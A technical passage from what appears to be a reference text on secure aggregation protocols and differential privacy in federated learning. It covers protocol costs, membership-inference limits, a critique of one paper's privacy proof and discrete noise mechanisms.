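Bonawitz and colleagues proved that an honest-but-curious server learns only the sum, even if it pools its knowledge with fewer than t clients. Anything such a group sees could have been simulated from its own inputs and the sum of everyone else's. That sum may cover only one client, however. In the example, after the dropout, client 1 could subtract its own 3 from 8 to learn client 2's update. A high threshold prevents sums over so few clients but tolerates fewer dropouts. To withstand a server that colludes with just under a third of the clients and may also break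 the protocol's rules, t must exceed two thirds of n. The sum then includes at least a third of the clients who aren't colluding.

### From all pairs to a few neighbours

The protocol adds a modest amount of data. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, a client sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would take to send the update unprotected. Most of the increase comes from the modulus, which must be large enough to hold the sum. A sum of 1,024 such numbers can need 26 bits, so each number is sent with 26 bits instead of 16.

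Computation was a bigger problem. For n clients and updates of d numbers, each client generates n masks of length d and computes on the order of n² values for the shares. Dropouts multiply the server's work. The server must regenerate the second mask of every survivor and, for each missing client, a pairwise mask with every survivor. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out, it regenerates 90,000 pairwise masks, and if 300 drop out, 210,000. In the 2017 tests, with 1,000 clients and updates of 100,000 numbers, each client needed 1.7 seconds of computation. The server needed 4.9 seconds without dropouts, 181 seconds when 10% of clients dropped out and 414 seconds when 30% did.

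*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) limits each client to exchanging masks and secret shares with a set of neighbours, whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. The graph of neighbours must stay connected even without the corrupt and missing clients. If it splits into separate clusters, the masks cancel within each cluster and the server learns a separate sum for each.

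A simplified calculation shows why so few neighbours can be enough. If a third of all n clients are corrupt or drop out, the chance that all k of a client's random neighbours are among them is about (1/3)^k, so the expected number of clients in this position is n·(1/3)^k. Keeping that number below one millionth takes 19 neighbours for a thousand clients and 32 for a billion. The real protocol needs more neighbours because it must also keep corrupt ones from collecting t shares, but the number still grows logarithmically with n. According to Bell and colleagues, if everyone follows the protocol, a billion clients can take part with the same load on each client as the 2017 protocol had with a thousand.

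### Clients that speak only once

Both protocols still make clients wait for each other. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ten suitable phones check in per second. At that rate, gathering 10,000 phones takes over 15 minutes, and the first may have gone offline by then. It would be better if a phone could send one message and leave.

If the server could compute a sum from the clients' messages alone, it could do so once with a certain client and once without, then subtract to find that client's update. One-message protocols therefore need helpers who release the key to only one sum. The helpers are usually a small committee of other clients, and the server must not be able to corrupt too many of them.

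LERNA, a 2023 design by Li, Lin and colleagues, has clients share their keys once and reuse this setup in every later aggregation. For 20,000 clients and updates of 50,000 numbers, each client sends about 2 GB during setup and 0.91 MB per aggregation after that. In *OPA*, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024) calculated that this setup is worthwhile compared with their own protocol only after more than 1,300 aggregations with the same committee.

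The one-shot private aggregation protocol needs no setup and can use a new committee each time. It relies on a pseudorandom generator G for which G(s₁) + G(s₂) is almost equal to G(s₁ + s₂). Each client masks its update with G(s_i), sends the result to the server and splits the seed s_i among the committee. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the total to the server. The server reconstructs the sum of the seeds, expands it once with G and subtracts the result from the sum of the masked updates, so the masks don't have to cancel. A client that never sends anything adds no mask to the sum, so the server doesn't have to correct for it.

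This works because sums of Shamir shares are shares of the sum. Suppose a second client hides the secret 2 in the line 2 + 3x, again modulo 11. Its shares are 5, 8 and 0. Adding them to the earlier shares 1, 6 and 0 gives 6, 3 and 0, which lie on the line 9 + 8x. At x = 0 that line equals 9, the sum of the secrets 7 and 2. No committee member needs to know either secret. The generator's small errors are harmless if clients leave enough space between encoded values. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou report 0.31 seconds of server computation for 1,000 clients. Their protocol requires that corrupt and missing members together make up less than a third of the committee. According to Flower's *Secure aggregation, one shot*, the open-source framework now includes one-shot aggregation from JPMorgan's researchers.

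Willow replaces the shared seeds with encryption. Client i draws a short key k_i and encrypts its update as

c_i = a·k_i + q·e_i + x_i,

where a is public, e_i is a small random error and q is a number larger than any entry of the final sum. It encrypts k_i separately under the committee's public key. The server adds up the ciphertexts, obtaining a·Σk_i + q·Σe_i + Σx_i, and also adds up the encrypted keys. The committee decrypts only the total key. After subtracting a·Σk_i, the server takes the remainder modulo q, which removes the errors and leaves Σx_i. The committee's work doesn't depend on the length of the updates.

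A dishonest client that sees the others' encrypted keys could exploit the addition by submitting the negative of their sum as its own key, so that everything cancels except the key of the next honest client to report. Willow therefore requires each client to prove that it knows the key it encrypted, without revealing it. These proofs take up most of the computing time, with up to 1.8 seconds for each client to produce and 407 milliseconds for the server to check. Flamingo, an earlier committee-based protocol, needed about 2.5 milliseconds of server time per client, but its clients come from a fixed list and have to be online when their turn comes. Willow's server can check the proofs in parallel, and Bell-Clark and colleagues put the cost of aggregating updates of ten million numbers from a million clients at under 50 cents. For updates of 100,000 numbers, each client uploads 494 KB.

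### Letting other clients do the adding

In DisAgg, Mehmood and colleagues have each client split its update into shares instead of masking it. The client sends one share to each member of a committee of aggregators, who are ordinary clients picked at random for that round. Each aggregator adds up the shares it receives, and the server reconstructs the total update from these sums. Clients shorten the shares by packing several numbers into one polynomial. Packing 1,331 numbers makes each share 1,331 times shorter than the update. The shares hide the update perfectly as long as no more than the chosen number of aggregators collude, whereas masks from a pseudorandom generator hide it only from attackers with limited computing power.

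The table below shows how computation grows in each design, for n clients, updates of d numbers and a committee of c members. The Willow entries come from Bell-Clark and colleagues, who leave out parameters such as the security parameter λ. The other entries come from Mehmood and colleagues, who set λ to 2,048.

| Protocol | Each client | Each committee member | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, all pairs | nd + n² | none | n²d |
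| 2020, neighbours | d log n + log² n | none | nd log n + n log² n |
| One-shot private aggregation | λd + c | λn | nd + c log c |
| Willow | d log n | c + log n | nd log n |
| DisAgg | d log c | nd | d log c |

DisAgg shifts work from the server and the ordinary clients to the aggregators. Mehmood and colleagues timed the computation on one machine and estimated transfer times from typical 5G speeds. DisAgg was 10% faster than one-shot private aggregation for updates of 1,000 numbers and 3.2 times as fast for 10,000. With 100,000 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, it was 4.6 times as fast.

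For larger cases, a formula predicts the speedup, which is roughly 25-fold with a million clients and a million numbers. But each aggregator would have to download 12 GB per round, which takes ten minutes at the assumed 20 MB per second and is a lot for a phone. A larger committee reduces the download to 269 MB per aggregator, but the speedup falls to threefold. A committee member in one-shot private aggregation downloads about 32 MB in the same setting.

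### What the exact sum still reveals

Faster protocols still give the server the exact sum, which doesn't satisfy differential privacy. Suppose the updates are a fixed function of the data, and the sum is s with one person's data and a different value s′ without it. The output s then has probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Differential privacy would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which no ε can satisfy unless δ is 1.

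Experiments that test only masked messages can overstate the privacy of secure aggregation, because the server also has the sum of the clients' updates. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), an attacker tried to guess whether an image belonged to a client's training data. Up to 70% of the images it picked out were members when it saw the client's unprotected model, against about 50%, no better than chance, when it saw the masked one, as the masks are meant to ensure.

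Two papers examine whether the other clients' updates hide each person's contribution as well as noise would. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) uses mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns from the sum, on average, about one client's data. In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), Ngo, Östman and colleagues object that the 2022 paper's bound can't be computed explicitly. They instead test the idea with an attack in which the server knows that a client submitted one of two possible updates and has to decide which, using only the exact sum from a single round.

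With many clients, the sum of the other clients' updates is approximately Gaussian, though its coordinates are correlated. The server simulates 25,000 client updates to estimate their mean and correlations. It then subtracts each of two candidate updates from the observed sum and checks which remainder is more plausible. Ngo and colleagues tested this with 60, 70 and 90 participating clients, using a single-layer network on census records (210 parameters) and handwritten digits (7,850 parameters). They searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair easiest to tell apart and ran 5,000 trials for each starting model.

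On the census data, the rates of false alarms and missed cases could both be as low as 0.5%. For Gaussian distributions, this corresponds to a μ of about 5.2, close to the value of 6 at which hardly any privacy remains. The error rates for the digits were even lower. Even ε = 7 would have required a δ above 0.1, and 5,000 trials are too few to demonstrate an ε much above 7. Going from 60 to 90 clients helped very little.

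The reason is the number of parameters. Suppose the numbers in an update have typical size r. Two opposite updates then differ by 2r in every coordinate, while the sum of n other updates varies by about r√n. Each coordinate separates the two possibilities by only 2/√n standard deviations, but the evidence accumulates over d coordinates, giving

μ ≥ 2√(d/n).

To bring μ down to 0.5, n must be at least 16 times d, so a model with a million parameters would need 16 million clients in each round. Splitting the model into smaller parts and aggregating them separately doesn't help, because the privacy losses of the parts add up.

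This attacker knows both candidate updates, which were chosen to be easy to distinguish, and can simulate the other clients. Because these advantages are unusual, the results rule out a useful differential privacy guarantee but do not show that a server could reconstruct an unknown update. Other test conditions favored the clients, since the test assumed independent updates and gave the server only the first round.

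More rounds can reveal more about individual updates because the group of participants changes. In the three-client example, the server learns that the updates from clients 1, 2 and 3 sum to 12. If client 3 is absent from the next round and the other updates stay the same, the sum is 8, so client 3's update was 4. Real updates change as the model improves, so one subtraction gives only a rough estimate. Over many rounds, however, the server collects sums from different known groups of clients and can look for patterns that consistently appear when a particular client participates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) showed that simple linear models can infer properties of individual clients' data in this way, using only the aggregated updates.

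## The first schemes with noise on the device, 2018 to 2021

With secure aggregation, each client can add a small share of the noise before masking its update and leave the rest to the others.

### Splitting the noise

Suppose 1,000 clients clip their updates to length 1, and the sum needs Gaussian noise with standard deviation 5 (variance 25). Each client can add Gaussian noise with variance 25/1,000 = 0.025, or a standard deviation of about 0.158. A sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the server receives exactly what a trusted server would have published, with ρ = 1/(2 · 25) = 0.02 for the round.

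If someone saw a single client's update, only that client's noise would protect it, and the privacy loss would be ρ = 1/(2 · 0.025) = 20, a thousand times as much. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the 2016 conversion gives ε = 1.07 for ρ = 0.02 and ε = 53 for ρ = 20. Almost all of the protection against the server therefore comes from secure aggregation and the other clients' noise.

If some clients might not add their share of the noise, the others must add more. *Secure Summation via Subset Sums* (2019) divides the required variance by the number of honest clients rather than the number of all clients. With 800 honest clients out of 1,000, each adds noise with standard deviation 0.177.

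### A hybrid scheme for a few institutions

Truex, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, applied this idea to small groups of institutions, such as three hospitals in the same city. Their scheme protects individual records, not whole institutions. The trust parameter t is the minimum number of parties that don't collude. If a party would need noise of variance σ² to protect its answer alone, it adds noise of variance only σ²/(t − 1). Dividing by t − 1 instead of t leaves enough noise even if one of the trusted parties subtracts its own noise from the result.

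The parties encrypt their noisy answers with a threshold version of the Paillier cryptosystem. Anyone can combine the ciphertexts into an encryption of the sum, but decrypting it takes n − t + 1 of the n parties, one more than the number who may collude. If five of ten parties are trustworthy (n = 10, t = 5), each party adds noise with variance σ²/4, and the noise in the sum has variance 2.5σ², compared with 10σ² under local differential privacy.

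In an experiment with ten parties that didn't collude, Truex and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | One party holds all data | Hybrid scheme | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.723 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.937 |

The scheme helps most when the privacy requirement is strict. Encryption takes about 1.1 milliseconds per parameter and decryption 7.1 milliseconds. Encrypting a million parameters one at a time would therefore take about 18 minutes and decrypting them about two hours, although computers can process the parameters in parallel.

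Truex and colleagues also trained decision trees, for which the parties only answer counting questions. Each answer goes straight into a sum, so the parties can split the noise as in the example with 1,000 clients. For the neural network, each party takes about 100 noisy steps on its own data before the aggregator adds anything up. Heikkilä (2024), in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, points out that the neural network version needs a separate privacy proof, which the 2018 paper doesn't give.

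### Noise at every local step

A more detailed attempt at such a proof came from Hu, Guo and Gong (2020), in *Concentrated Differentially Private and Utility Preserving Federated Learning*. They combined local gradient noise, secure aggregation and zCDP in a version of federated averaging, and published a revised analysis as *Concentrated Differentially Private Federated Learning With Performance Analysis* (2021). Their formulas use these symbols:

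| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, r | devices in total, and devices that the server selects in each round |
| T, τ | number of rounds, and local steps per round |
| m, γ | training records on each device, and records in one batch |
| G | largest allowed length of one record's gradient |
| η | learning rate |
| σ | standard deviation of the noise in one local step on one device |
| C_i | number of rounds for which the server selects device i |

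The symbol σ no longer stands for the noise in the final sum. C_i is a count of rounds, while C without a subscript is still the clipping bound for a whole update.

The algorithm differs from ordinary federated averaging in the local step, which becomes

w ← w − η(g + z),

where g is the average gradient of a batch and z is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. After τ such steps, the device masks its model and uploads it, and the server averages the r models.

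The masks cancel in pairs, as in the 2017 protocol, but each pair of devices agrees on random seeds only once, at enrolment. In each later round, a device feeds these seeds and the round number into a pseudorandom function to get new masks, so the server only has to announce who is taking part. This saves communication over many rounds, but each device must first agree on seeds with every other device, including those it may never share a round with.

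### From one gradient to a total ρ

The analysis protects single records under replacement adjacency. It has five steps.

1. Clipping limits each record's gradient to length G. Replacing one record in a batch of γ changes the average gradient by at most 2G/γ.
2. With noise of standard deviation σ, one local step therefore has ρ = (2G/γ)²/(2σ²) = 2G²/(γ²σ²).
3. The device shuffles its m records and divides them into m/γ batches, so each record appears once per pass through the data. In τ steps the device makes τγ/m passes, which Hu and colleagues require to be a whole number. The privacy loss counts only the steps that use the record, so the local model has ρ = (τγ/m) · 2G²/(γ²σ²) = 2τG²/(mγσ²).
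4. A lemma states that replacing one record changes the final local model by at most 2ητG/γ. From this and the ρ in step 3, Hu and colleagues infer that the local model carries Gaussian noise with variance mτη²σ²/γ.
5. The sum contains r independent noisy models, so they multiply this variance by r. Changing one record on one device shifts the sum by no more than it shifts that device's model, so ρ falls by a factor of r.

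Adding up ρ over the rounds that device i joins gives

ρ = 2C_iτG²/(rmγσ²),

and the 2016 conversion turns this into ε.

For example, take m = 1,000 records, batches of γ = 100, τ = 10 steps, r = 10 devices, G = 1 and σ = 0.1. The ten steps make one pass through the data, so the local model has ρ = 0.02. The formula then gives ρ = 0.002 for one round and ρ = 0.02 for ten.

Both versions of the paper misprint the definition of zCDP as E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)ρ), omitting the factor α from the second exponent. The printed condition would limit the largest possible privacy loss to ρ, which no amount of Gaussian noise can do. The error does not affect the result, because the lemmas that Hu and colleagues use for Gaussian noise, composition and conversion are based on the correct definition.

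### What the noise does to training

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how well the noisy algorithm trains. Let f be the average training loss over all devices, f* its minimum and w₀ the starting model. K = Tτ is the number of local steps in the whole run, and d is the number of parameters. The constant L limits how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves, and β² limits the variance of a single record's gradient. If w̄_k is the average of the participating devices' models at step k, then

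(1/K) Σ_k E‖∇f(w̄_k)‖² ≤ 2(f(w₀) − f*)/(ηK) + ηLβ²/(2γ) + ηLdσ²/(2r) + (τ − 1)(2τ − 1) · [2η²L²β²/(3γ) + η²L²dσ²(r + 1)/(3r)].

The left-hand side is the average squared length of the gradient, which is zero at a minimum or any other stationary point. The bound holds for non-convex losses, provided the learning rate satisfies 5ηL + 3τ²η²L² ≤ 1. Hu and colleagues derive a similar bound for the distance from the minimum of a strongly convex loss.

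The first term on the right-hand side reflects the distance from the starting point to the minimum and shrinks with more steps. The second comes from training on batches instead of all the data. The third is the effect of privacy noise on the averaged model. It shrinks as more devices take part in each round but grows with the number of parameters, because every parameter gets its own noise.

The terms in square brackets arise because the devices' models drift apart between uploads, and they vanish when τ = 1. The second also contains σ², but its factor (r + 1)/r stays close to 1 however many devices take part. Averaging at the end of the round can't undo this effect because each device has already computed gradients at its own noisy model. With r = 10 and τ = 10, the largest permitted value of ηL is 0.05. At that value, the drift caused by noise contributes about 63 times as much to the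 bound as the third term.

Hu and colleagues conclude that their algorithm converges at the same asymptotic rate as federated averaging without noise. This treats σ as fixed while K grows, which means that privacy gets steadily worse. If the privacy budget is fixed instead and a device joins its expected share of rounds, C_i = Tr/n, the formula for ρ requires

σ² = 2KG²/(nmγρ).

The noise variance is then proportional to the number of steps. The paper's learning rate falls as 1/√K, so the third term grows as √K. Training longer under a fixed budget therefore eventually makes the bound worse.

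### Where the privacy proof breaks down

The following analysis is this reference's own, except where it names a source. Steps 1 to 3 of the privacy proof are sound, and they show that a record is protected even from someone who sees every local step its device takes. Steps 4 and 5 are meant to account for the extra protection from the other devices' noise. They are valid for one local step, but not in general for several.

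With one local step, every device computes its gradient at the model that the server broadcast. Replacing a record moves the sum of the models by at most 2ηG/γ. The r devices contribute noise with total variance rη²σ², so

ρ = (2ηG/γ)²/(2rη²σ²) = 2G²/(rγ²σ²).

This is exactly 1/r of the value for a single device, as claimed.

With several local steps, the first problem is the variance in step 4. Hu and colleagues calculate how much noise would produce the ρ from step 3 if the sensitivity were 2ητG/γ, instead of adding up the noise the device used. The τ local steps add noise with a total variance of τη²σ², not counting how later steps transform it. The inferred variance is m/γ times that total, or ten times in the example above. The two differ because step 3 counts only the local steps that use the changed record, while the sensitivity in step 4 counts all τ.

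The second, more fundamental difficulty is that the lemma's sensitivity derivation evaluates the gradients for both datasets at the same local model. The derivation expresses the local model as the starting model minus η times the sum of all its gradients, then compares the two datasets' gradients one step at a time. But the two local models differ after the first step that uses the changed record, so every later gradient differs too, even for batches that don't contain the record.

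Clipping guarantees only that each average gradient has length at most G, so two runs with the same noise can end up as far as 2ητG apart, which is γ times the lemma's bound. In the example, this distance is a hundred times the stated sensitivity, and ρ depends on the square of the sensitivity.

The device's own noise covers these later differences because it is added at every step, so the model used to compute the next gradient is already noisy. The other devices' noise enters only when the server adds up the final models. By then, local training may have amplified a small difference into one too large for that noise to hide.

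This can make the claimed guarantee false. Suppose a model has a single parameter w that starts at 0, and a device uses all 100 of its records in each of two local steps. Ninety-nine records have the loss −G|w|, so they push w further from 0 but have no effect when it is exactly 0. The last record always pushes w right in dataset D and left in D′. The noise level is σ = G/100, which makes the noise in each step as large as the push from one record. A hundred devices take part, and the other 99 have constant losses, so they contribute only noise.

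In the first step, only the last record has any effect. It shifts w by ησ in a direction that depends on the record, and the noise has standard deviation ησ, so w moves in that direction with probability 84%. In the second step, the other 99 records push w a further 99ησ in whichever direction it moved. The other devices' noise has a standard deviation of only about 14ησ, so the server can use the sign of the summed change to guess the dataset correctly 84% of the time. The formula gives ρ = 0.04 for this round, but by Pinsker's inequality, 0.04-zCDP would limit any attacker to guessing correctly at most 57% of the time.

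The example is contrived, but it satisfies the privacy theorem's only assumption, that gradients have length at most G. Ordinary training would rarely amplify one record's effect this much. A proof can use that fact only if it bounds the amplification.

### What smoothness can rescue

One can recover part of the saving if moving the model by some distance changes each record's gradient by at most L times that distance. Clipping preserves this property. Imagine running the device on both datasets with the same noise. A step that uses the changed record pushes the two models at most 2ηG/γ further apart, and any step can stretch the existing gap by a factor of at most 1 + ηL. After p passes through the data, the gap is at most

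(1 + ηL)^(τ−1) · p · 2ηG/γ.

Only the noise from the last local step is certain to reach the sum as independent Gaussian noise, because each later gradient depends on all the earlier noise. This noise has variance η²σ² on each device and rη²σ² in the sum. If the learning rate also meets the condition of the convergence theorem, the stretching factor stays below 1.79. A round then satisfies zCDP with ρ at most 3.2p times Hu and colleagues' value. With one pass per round, most of the benefit of a large r remains. With ten devices and four or more passes, the bound is no better than the one for a single device. It also doesn't cover networks with the common ReLU activation, whose gradients can be discontinuous.

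*Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) likewise compares two runs with the same noise. Its analysis requires each gradient step to be contractive, meaning it brings any two models closer together, so a difference caused by one record fades over later steps. Gradient steps are contractive for strongly convex problems if the learning rate is small enough, but not for neural networks in general.

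With existing techniques, Heikkilä writes, clients must either take one local step per round and rely on their combined noise, or take several steps and each add enough noise to protect themselves alone. Heikkilä gives conditions under which clients can count everyone's noise at each local step even though they communicate only once per round. In experiments with few rounds, this analysis raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points on a set of clothing images and about 4 points on two other datasets.

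### Clipping the whole update

If the aim is to protect each client's whole dataset, the client can take any number of local training steps without noise, then clip its whole update to length C and add its share of the noise once.

As Heikkilä notes, the number of local steps no longer affects the guarantee, since clipping and noise come after all of them. However much local training amplifies a record's effect, the clipped update has length at most C. The calculation for 1,000 clients at the start of this section therefore applies exactly, giving ρ = 0.02 per round under zero-out adjacency, or 0.08 under replacement adjacency.

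The disadvantage is that the bound doesn't shrink when a device holds thousands of records, because it allows for one record changing the entire update. This is acceptable for large numbers of phones, where the aim is usually to protect all of a user's data. With ten hospitals, the same total noise of 5 leaves noise of 0.5 in each coordinate of the average. For a model with only 100 parameters, the noise vector would typically have length 5, while the average update can't be longer than 1. Record-level protection for a few institutions therefore still needs either one step per round or an analysis that limits the amplification.

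### Tests on census data

Hu and colleagues tested their scheme on Adult, a standard set of 48,842 records with 14 attributes such as age, education and occupation. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They divided the records among 16 devices, with 3,052 on each, and used 80% for training. They trained a logistic regression model and a three-layer neural network, with ten devices taking part in each round. They set δ = 10⁻⁴ and averaged the results of five runs.

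The paper's main comparison was with a scheme in which each device takes only one noisy step per round. Both schemes had a privacy budget of ε = 10. Logistic regression ran for 20 rounds, with ten local steps per round in the new scheme, and the neural network ran for 50 rounds with five. The new scheme learned faster and reached higher accuracy with both models. The paper's formula for the one-step scheme divides ρ by all 16 devices, although only the ten selected ones add noise. This gives the one-step scheme slightly too little noise, so the error doesn't explain why that scheme did worse.

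Hu and colleagues also ran their own scheme with and without secure aggregation at several values of ε, with logistic regression taking two local steps per round. Accuracy was higher with secure aggregation every time. Without it there is no division by r = 10, so each device has to add √10, or about 3.2, times as much noise. Hu and colleagues assumed the privacy theorem holds in this comparison, so the experiment shows that less noise makes a better model but doesn't test whether the smaller amount is enough to protect the data.

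By the 2016 conversion, ε = 10 corresponds to a total ρ of 1.82. The sound part of the proof, which ignores the other devices' noise, gives ρ = 18.2, or ε of about 44. Logistic regression has a smooth loss, so the bound from the previous analysis may improve on this. With one pass per round and a small enough learning rate, it gives ρ = 5.8, or ε of about 20. It is unclear whether the experiments meet these conditions, because the paper doesn't report the learning rate, the batch size or the clipping bound.

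The theorem also restricts the batch size, because it requires the local steps to make up whole passes through the data. With about 2,440 training records per device and two local steps, each batch would have to contain at least 1,220 records. The chosen δ of 10⁻⁴ is also large. It is nearly four times 1/n, where n is the total number of training records, while *How to DP-fy ML* recommends a value far below 1/n.

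Separate runs varied the noise and the number of local steps. More local steps reduced the loss faster at first but left it at a higher level, as the convergence bound predicts. With σ = 0.001 and 40 local steps, the loss of the logistic regression model fell for about 40 rounds and then rose again. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to noise that kept accumulating after the model stopped improving.

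### Missing devices, integers and curious participants

Even with a single local step, the scheme depends on every selected device having a stable connection, which Hu and colleagues assume but real devices may not have. Their protocol has no secret shares with which the server could reconstruct a missing device's masks, so if one device drops out after the server's announcement, the whole sum is unusable.

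The privacy analysis also uses real-valued Gaussian noise, whereas masks work only on integers. Hu and colleagues say that devices convert their models to integers before masking, but they don't analyse how rounding and modular arithmetic affect the noise or the sensitivity.

Dividing by r also assumes that nobody can remove any of the r noise contributions. But the paper counts curious devices among the possible attackers, and a participating device can subtract its own noise, leaving only the noise of the r − 1 others. With ten devices, ρ is then 11% higher than the formula gives. The t − 1 in the formula of Truex and colleagues accounts for this. The 2020 preprint also mentions devices that collude with the server or with each other. Colluding devices could remove more noise, but the preprint's formula does not account for them. The 2021 version no longer mentions collusion.

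### Full noise on every device

*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) presents DDP-SA as distributed differential privacy. Each client adds enough noise for itself, so it does not depend on the other clients' noise. It clips its per-record gradients, sums them and adds Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the clipping bound. This is the full amount for local differential privacy. The client then splits the noisy gradient into random shares for several intermediate servers, which add up the shares they receive and forward the totals.

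The noise scale doesn't depend on the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation about 32 times what a single client's protection requires. In return, a client keeps its formal guarantee even if every other participant colludes or drops out. It also keeps that guarantee if all the intermediate servers pool their shares, since the pooled shares would reveal only an update with full local noise.

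Wei and colleagues acknowledge that adding secure aggregation leaves the formal guarantee the same as with local noise alone. They argue that hiding individual updates still helps in practice against eavesdroppers and a curious server. That is reasonable, but their privacy analysis does not account for this benefit, and clients must add as much noise as they would without secure aggregation. The earlier schemes used secure aggregation to reduce that noise.

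The DDP-SA experiments are very small. They fitted the three-parameter equation y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 to 10,000 synthetic points divided among two to six clients. At ε = 0.1 per round, DDP-SA explained 96.7% of the variance in the test data, compared with 93.6% for local noise without secret sharing. Secure aggregation can't be the reason for the better result when both schemes use the same noise and training settings, because splitting numbers into shares and adding them up again doesn't remove noise, and rounding to ten decimal places has a negligible effect.

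The privacy loss over the whole run is also much larger than 0.1. DDP-SA needed 2,436 rounds to converge, which gives ε of about 47 at δ = 10⁻⁴ by the advanced composition formula in the paper. Accounting with zCDP instead gives ρ = 0.1²/2 = 0.005 per round and 12.2 in total, which converts to ε of about 33. Neither figure includes the privacy loss from choosing Δ. Wei and colleagues set Δ to the median length of the unclipped gradients over training, which depends on the private data.

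## Noise for integer arithmetic: the discrete mechanisms of 2018 to 2022 and their successors

Secure aggregation adds integers modulo m, but model updates and Gaussian noise are real-valued. Most early schemes, including Hu and colleagues', ignored this difference. Kairouz and colleagues list Truex and colleagues' hybrid scheme among the others that did not account for finite precision and modular arithmetic.

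### How rounding can erase the noise

With secure aggregation, clients have to round their noisy updates before the addition. The server then sees a sum of rounded values, which isn't a function of the unrounded sum, so the privacy proof for Gaussian noise no longer applies. Rounding after the addition would preserve the guarantee, because processing an output never weakens its privacy guarantee.

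Suppose 10,000 clients each hold a whole number and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05. Without rounding, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 5. But if every client rounds to the nearest whole number before masking, its noise has an effect only when it exceeds 0.5, or ten standard deviations. This practically never happens, so the server receives the exact sum.

A finer grid avoids this extreme, but the rounded noise still isn't Gaussian. Bao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Skellam Mixture Mechanism*, point out that the usual proofs rely on sums of independent Gaussians being Gaussian and on a tight bound for the Rényi divergence between two Gaussians, and that rounded noise has neither property. They also cite Mironov's earlier result that limited floating-point precision can let an attacker recover a whole database from a few supposedly private answers. A program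 can avoid both problems by sampling integer noise exactly.

### Binomial noise and impossible totals

In cpSGD (Agarwal, Suresh and colleagues, 2018), each client rounds its gradient to integers and adds binomial noise, which is the number of heads in a series of coin flips, shifted to have mean zero. The clients' flips together form one longer series, so the total noise is also binomial. With enough flips, it resembles Gaussian noise.

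Binomial noise is bounded, unlike Gaussian noise. If the clients flip 100 coins in total, the lowest possible sum occurs when all of them land tails. Adding another client's data that raises the sum by 1 would make this lowest sum impossible, so anyone who observes it knows the data are missing. The privacy loss Z is then infinite. This happens with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, which a small δ easily covers. But zCDP bounds the average of e^((α−1)Z), and a single infinite value makes that average infinite, so no finite ρ exists, however many coins the clients flip.

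A system with binomial noise therefore can't add up ρ over its training rounds. When Bao and colleagues tested cpSGD on two ten-class image sets, they used the better of simple and advanced composition, but its accuracy stayed below 20% in every setting.

Rounding also increases the noise cpSGD needs. The scheme rounds stochastically, so 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 with probability 70%. The rounded vector is correct on average but can be much longer than the original. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a vector whose entries all equal 0.01 could round to a vector of ones, which is 100 times as long. The sensitivity has to allow for this extra length, and the noise grows with the sensitivity.

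### From a real update to integers and back

The distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism of Kairouz and colleagues draws its noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which assigns each integer y a probability proportional to e^(−y²/(2s²)) for a chosen scale s. The mechanism gives a zCDP guarantee and limits how much rounding can increase an update's norm.

In this section, σ is the standard deviation of one client's noise, γ is the spacing of the grid to which clients round, and d is the number of parameters. (The previous section used γ for the batch size.) Each client takes five steps:

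1. It clips its update to length C and divides it by γ, so that one grid step becomes 1.
2. It rotates the vector to spread large entries over all coordinates.
3. It rounds every coordinate stochastically. If the result is too long, it discards it and rounds again.
4. It adds discrete Gaussian noise with scale σ/γ to every coordinate.
5. It reduces the result modulo m and passes it to secure aggregation.

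The server interprets totals above m/2 as negative numbers, reverses the rotation and multiplies by γ.

The rotation saves communication by allowing a smaller m. Suppose 1,000 clients send updates of length 1 that all lie on the same coordinate. That coordinate's total is 1,000, and m must be large enough to hold it. If the rotation spreads the updates evenly over 2²⁰ (about a million) coordinates, each total is only 1,000/1,024, or about 0.98.

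To rotate its vector, a client flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates and multiplies the result by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. In four dimensions, the matrix turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (½, ½, ½, ½). It also does the reverse, so a flat update could become concentrated, but the random signs make that unlikely. All clients use the same signs, which can be public because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on them. A fast algorithm needs only about d log d operations, but d must be a power of two, so clients may have to pad their vectors with zeros, which nearly doubles the length in the worst case. A rotation based on the Fourier transform would need at most one extra zero.

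Clients repeat the rounding until the vector's length is within the assumed limit, which bounds the sensitivity. If they accepted every result, a vector could, with small probability, exceed this limit, and its privacy guarantee would fail. The repetition slightly biases the rounded values. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1 − β, so the parameter β limits how often clients have to repeat the step. Kairouz and colleagues mostly used β = e^(−1/2), which gives a success probability of at least 39%.

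### Why the noise shares don't add up exactly

A single discrete Gaussian satisfies the same zCDP bound as the continuous kind, but the sum of two isn't a discrete Gaussian. If both have scale s, the probability that they add up to z is proportional to

e^(−z²/(4s²)) · Σₓ e^(−(x − z/2)²/s²),

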